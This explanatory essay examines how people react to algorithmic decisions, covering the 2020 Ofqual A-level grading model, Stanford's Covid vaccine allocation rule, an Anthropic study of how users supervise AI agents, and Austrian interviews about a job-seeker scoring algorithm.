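In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's exams because of the coronavirus, including A-levels, which determine university places for many 18-year-olds. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank their students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how a model then predicted how many of each grade a school would have got, mainly from its results in earlier years. The ranking determined which student received which grade. A student's grade therefore depended partly on how well earlier students at the same school had done.

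Ofqual tested about a dozen models and chose the one that predicted grades most accurately, though it also considered how easy each would be to explain to schools. It did not want to use the teachers' estimates alone because they were optimistic and would have raised the share of A*, the highest grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year.

Students received their results on 13 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates and 2.2% were higher. Of the 274,566 students, 192,376 (70%) had at least one grade that differed from their teachers' estimate. BBC News' *A-levels and GCSEs* describes a would-be medical student who was predicted AAB and received EED.

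Students protested across the UK. The government first promised appeals based on mock exams. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the House of Commons Education Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2020) that Ofqual published rules for these appeals on Saturday afternoon, that the education secretary objected to them that evening, and that by Sunday night Ofqual had decided to drop the model's grades. On Monday 17 August, four days after results day, the government announced that students would get their teachers' grade unless the model's was higher. Of the final A-level grades, 97.8% matched the teachers' estimates.

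The protests fit what people say in experiments about wanting a way to challenge a decision. There was an appeals process, but the committee's chair complained that pupils could not simply appeal through their head teacher if they thought a grade unfair. Appeals also take time, and universities were already filling their places. Ministers could replace a grade within days, but a pupil who had lost a place at medical school might not get it back.

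It is less clear that students objected to algorithms themselves. The model lowered about 95% of the grades it changed, so most affected students stood to gain from getting their teachers' grades back. Students also kept the model's grade in the 15,939 cases where it was higher.

#### Accurate for the country, wrong for the student

The reversal need not contradict Nussberger's finding that people favour accuracy when the stakes are high, even though Ofqual had chosen its model for accuracy. Taylor gave the committee an example that helps to explain why. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year about 200 of them would get a B on the day, so the model gave 200 of them a B, but all 1,000 could reasonably regard themselves as A students.

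Giving everyone an A would be correct in 800 cases. If *x* of the 200 downgraded students would really have got a B, the number of correct grades under the model is:

*x* + 800 − (200 − *x*) = 600 + 2*x*

Downgrading 200 students therefore produces more correct grades only if over 100 of them would really have got a B. If the teachers' ranking were no better than chance, only 40 would have, and the model would get 680 grades right, compared with 800 if nobody were downgraded. The national results would look normal whether or not the ranking was accurate. So someone who cares most about accuracy could reject a model that reproduces the national results but gets more individual grades wrong.

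Ofqual's tests on 2019 data don't show how often this happened. The model put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but that would include a student who deserved an A and got a B.

#### Understanding the model

Taylor apologised to students for grades whose basis they could not understand. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the models used by exam regulators in all four UK nations lost the public's confidence. The regulators held back the full details of their models until results day, reviewed few individual results beforehand and relied on appeals to correct mistakes.

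A better explanation might not have helped. A strong student at a weak school would have learned from it that her grade was low partly because of pupils who had left years earlier, and she might have found that harder to accept than an unexplained grade.

Many people also believed that the models hurt poorer students. The Office for Statistics Regulation considers this belief a key cause of the anger, although the regulators' analyses found that gaps between groups had not widened. Independent schools did gain, partly because the model gave teachers' estimates more weight in small classes. In 2019, their share of grades at A or above was 20.2 percentage points higher than that of academies, the most common type of state school in the data. This lead grew to 23.3 points with the model's grades and to 24.5 after the reversal.

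### Vaccines at Stanford

In December 2020, Stanford's hospital had 5,000 first doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) reports that only seven of the hospital's more than 1,300 residents were on the list to get one. Residents are doctors in training, and they often treated Covid patients. The list included some senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

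The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) describes the rule behind the vaccine priority list, which gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48 based on factors such as age and how common Covid was. The rule favoured people over 65 or under 25, and most residents are between those ages. Residents also apparently had no fixed place of work to enter, which lowered their priority further.

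BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that a hospital director told protesters the algorithm "clearly didn't work". Officials had called the algorithm very complex, but the journalist Karen Hao, who investigated the case, says in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that it was just a set of rules turned into numbers. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, quote a Harvard epidemiologist who thought a simple trial would have exposed the problem. The hospital could have asked staff for their age, job and level of training and checked who ranked highest.

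The rule was easy to interpret, but this did not help residents because they did not know it. They did not accept the algorithm as an excuse. One pointed out that people had written it and reviewed its results several times. The chief residents wrote that the hospital's leaders had known about the error for days and decided not to correct it. The chief medical officer said the lists had been meant for review and that people had mistaken them for final ones.

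More than 200 residents and fellows protested on 18 December. The hospital dropped the score and asked department heads to name the staff at highest risk. By the following Monday night, it had vaccinated over 600 residents and fellows.

### The two cases and the four features

The two cases compare as follows, though some of the entries are open to dispute:

| | Exam grades | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
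| Reversibility | Ministers could replace grades, but universities were filling their places | The hospital could redirect unused doses, but nobody could undo an infection caught while waiting |
| Required expertise | Considerable: teachers knew their students' work | Considerable, and the protesters had medical training themselves |
| Personal exposure | Certain for every A-level student that year | Certain for every member of staff |
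| Scale | 274,566 students | Thousands of staff at one hospital |

The two cases differ most clearly in scale, and people protested in both, so a decision doesn't have to affect a whole country to provoke protests. In both cases, the stakes were high, the harm was partly irreversible, the protesters were personally affected, and most of them stood to get a better result from the human alternative. Any of these features could have been enough to provoke the protests, and a comparison of two cases can't separate their effects.

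Personal exposure may not be necessary for people to act. Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020) describes an 18-year-old who threatened legal action over the grading model in support of fellow students whose grades it had lowered.

Both cases are also well known because they went wrong. Hao contacted other hospitals and found that many ranked their staff by a simpler rule, usually based on department alone. If a hundred hospitals use a formula and one provokes a protest, the news will cover that one. We can learn from such stories how people react to a failure, but not how often they accept an algorithm's decision.

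### How users supervise AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 to examine its customers' everyday use of AI agents, which are software that acts for its user. The study took a random sample of 998,481 single actions, such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's Claude models. It also analysed whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent.

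Claude judged from the surrounding text whether each action in the sample was reversible and whether a human was involved. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data, but they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. By these classifications, irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of the sample, and 73% of actions had some human involvement. The second figure is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

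The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible still amount to about 8,000 in the sample. Counting individual actions also makes irreversible tasks look rarer than they are. If an agent edits a file 99 times and then emails it to a customer, only 1% of its actions are irreversible, but the task as a whole can't be undone. Nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where repeated edits are common.

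In Claude Code, users supervised the agent differently as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent never had to ask for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. Newer users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, although not every interruption is a correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

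The rise in automatic approval is weaker evidence of growing trust. Claude Code asks for approval unless the user changes the settings, and new users may not have changed them yet. Constant requests are also tiresome, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A user who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day may have no more control than one who has switched the requests off, and may trust Claude Code at least as much.

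The figures could rise even if no one changed their habits. Suppose 20 of 100 new users let the agent work without approval. If 50 of the other 80 stop using the product, the share who let it work without approval rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50).

The study gives no separate approval rate for irreversible actions, so these data are little help in judging how reversibility affects supervision. The students who wanted to approve an agent's email before it was sent may have been typical. Experienced programmers could want the same and still let an agent edit files freely, since they can restore an earlier version.

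Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, even if difficult work needs more supervision. Programmers can also test the result afterwards. Anthropic expects users to hand over control more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Most of these actions are not decisions about a person, and the user who supervises the agent often isn't the person it affects. A customer who receives an agent's email had no chance to approve it. A benefit claimant is in a similar position, so the fact that programmers are relaxed about their agents doesn't mean that claimants will accept an AI decision.

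### What people ask before they decide

People subject to an AI decision can still ask questions about the system. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in Austria, each about one of two systems. One was an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work, which a company developed for the Austrian employment agency but never went into use. The other was a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. The participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers.

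Participants spent 15 minutes asking whatever they liked, then another 15 asking questions with the help of a list from AI practitioners. They raised many of their questions about data and technical details only after seeing the list. They then voted on whether to adopt the system.

Some questions correspond to the four features, although Schmude and colleagues did not sort them that way. One job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal, and a care worker asked how quickly someone could report a false alarm. Both questions concern reversibility. A counsellor explained that some people open up only after several conversations and asked whether there would still be room for them, a question about a skill the algorithm might lack. Several participants asked how the algorithm would handle their own case, and another asked whether it would apply to every part of the population.

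Participants also asked 18 questions about why anyone wanted to introduce the system, a topic that none of the four features covers. Most of these were about the job algorithm. Some participants suspected that it would serve the employment agency's interests instead of theirs. Explaining how the model calculates a score doesn't address that concern.

The wristband won by 11 votes to 1, while the job algorithm lost by 6 to 5, with one abstention. Current and former job-seekers voted 4 to 2 against the algorithm, and counsellors voted 3 to 2 in favour. The difference between the two groups is in the same direction as the gap between benefit claimants and other people in the study of welfare decisions, but a single changed vote could have removed most of it.

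Getting answers to their questions did not make all participants more favourable to the system. One counsellor learned that the job algorithm took account of the regional labour market, partly as a stand-in for where a person lives, and called this discriminatory. Nine participants became more confident in their decision, but only four felt they understood the system better, and six felt they understood it less. People may not notice how much they don't know until they start asking questions.

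The interviews were more realistic than most surveys because participants chose what to find out and many had experience of similar systems. But participants were not waiting for an algorithmic decision about themselves. Someone who was might care less about the system's purpose and more about how to get the result changed.

### Whether hypothetical questions are worth asking

Surveys about imagined AI decisions can be useful because authorities often have to make rules before there is any conduct to observe, which is why Nussberger and colleagues studied attitudes. Ofqual had less than five months between the cancellation of exams and results day, and no earlier year group had received grades from such a model. Students could not choose between grading systems, so nobody could infer their preferences from their conduct until they protested.

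Waiting to see how people behave also means that somebody has to live through the failure. The damage can continue after a decision is reversed. In January 2021 the education secretary said of that year's grades, "we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worries that public bodies will now avoid statistical models even where they would be useful.

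Ofqual had reason to expect problems with its exam results algorithm. It had first advised the government to hold exams with social distancing. The Independent's *Ofqual ‘chose to carry on’ despite concerns over exam results algorithm* reports the view of the House of Commons Education Committee's chair that Ofqual went ahead despite "serious doubts". Taylor told the committee that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept the model.

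A hypothetical question could have tested that belief, but only if it asked about the effect on individual students. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that where the regulators did test whether their plans were acceptable, they asked mainly about how grades would be calculated and not about that effect. A student might well approve of a process that keeps standards the same from year to year, but answer differently if asked to imagine that her teacher had predicted an A, that the model had given her a B because of her school's past results, and that her university place depended on the A.
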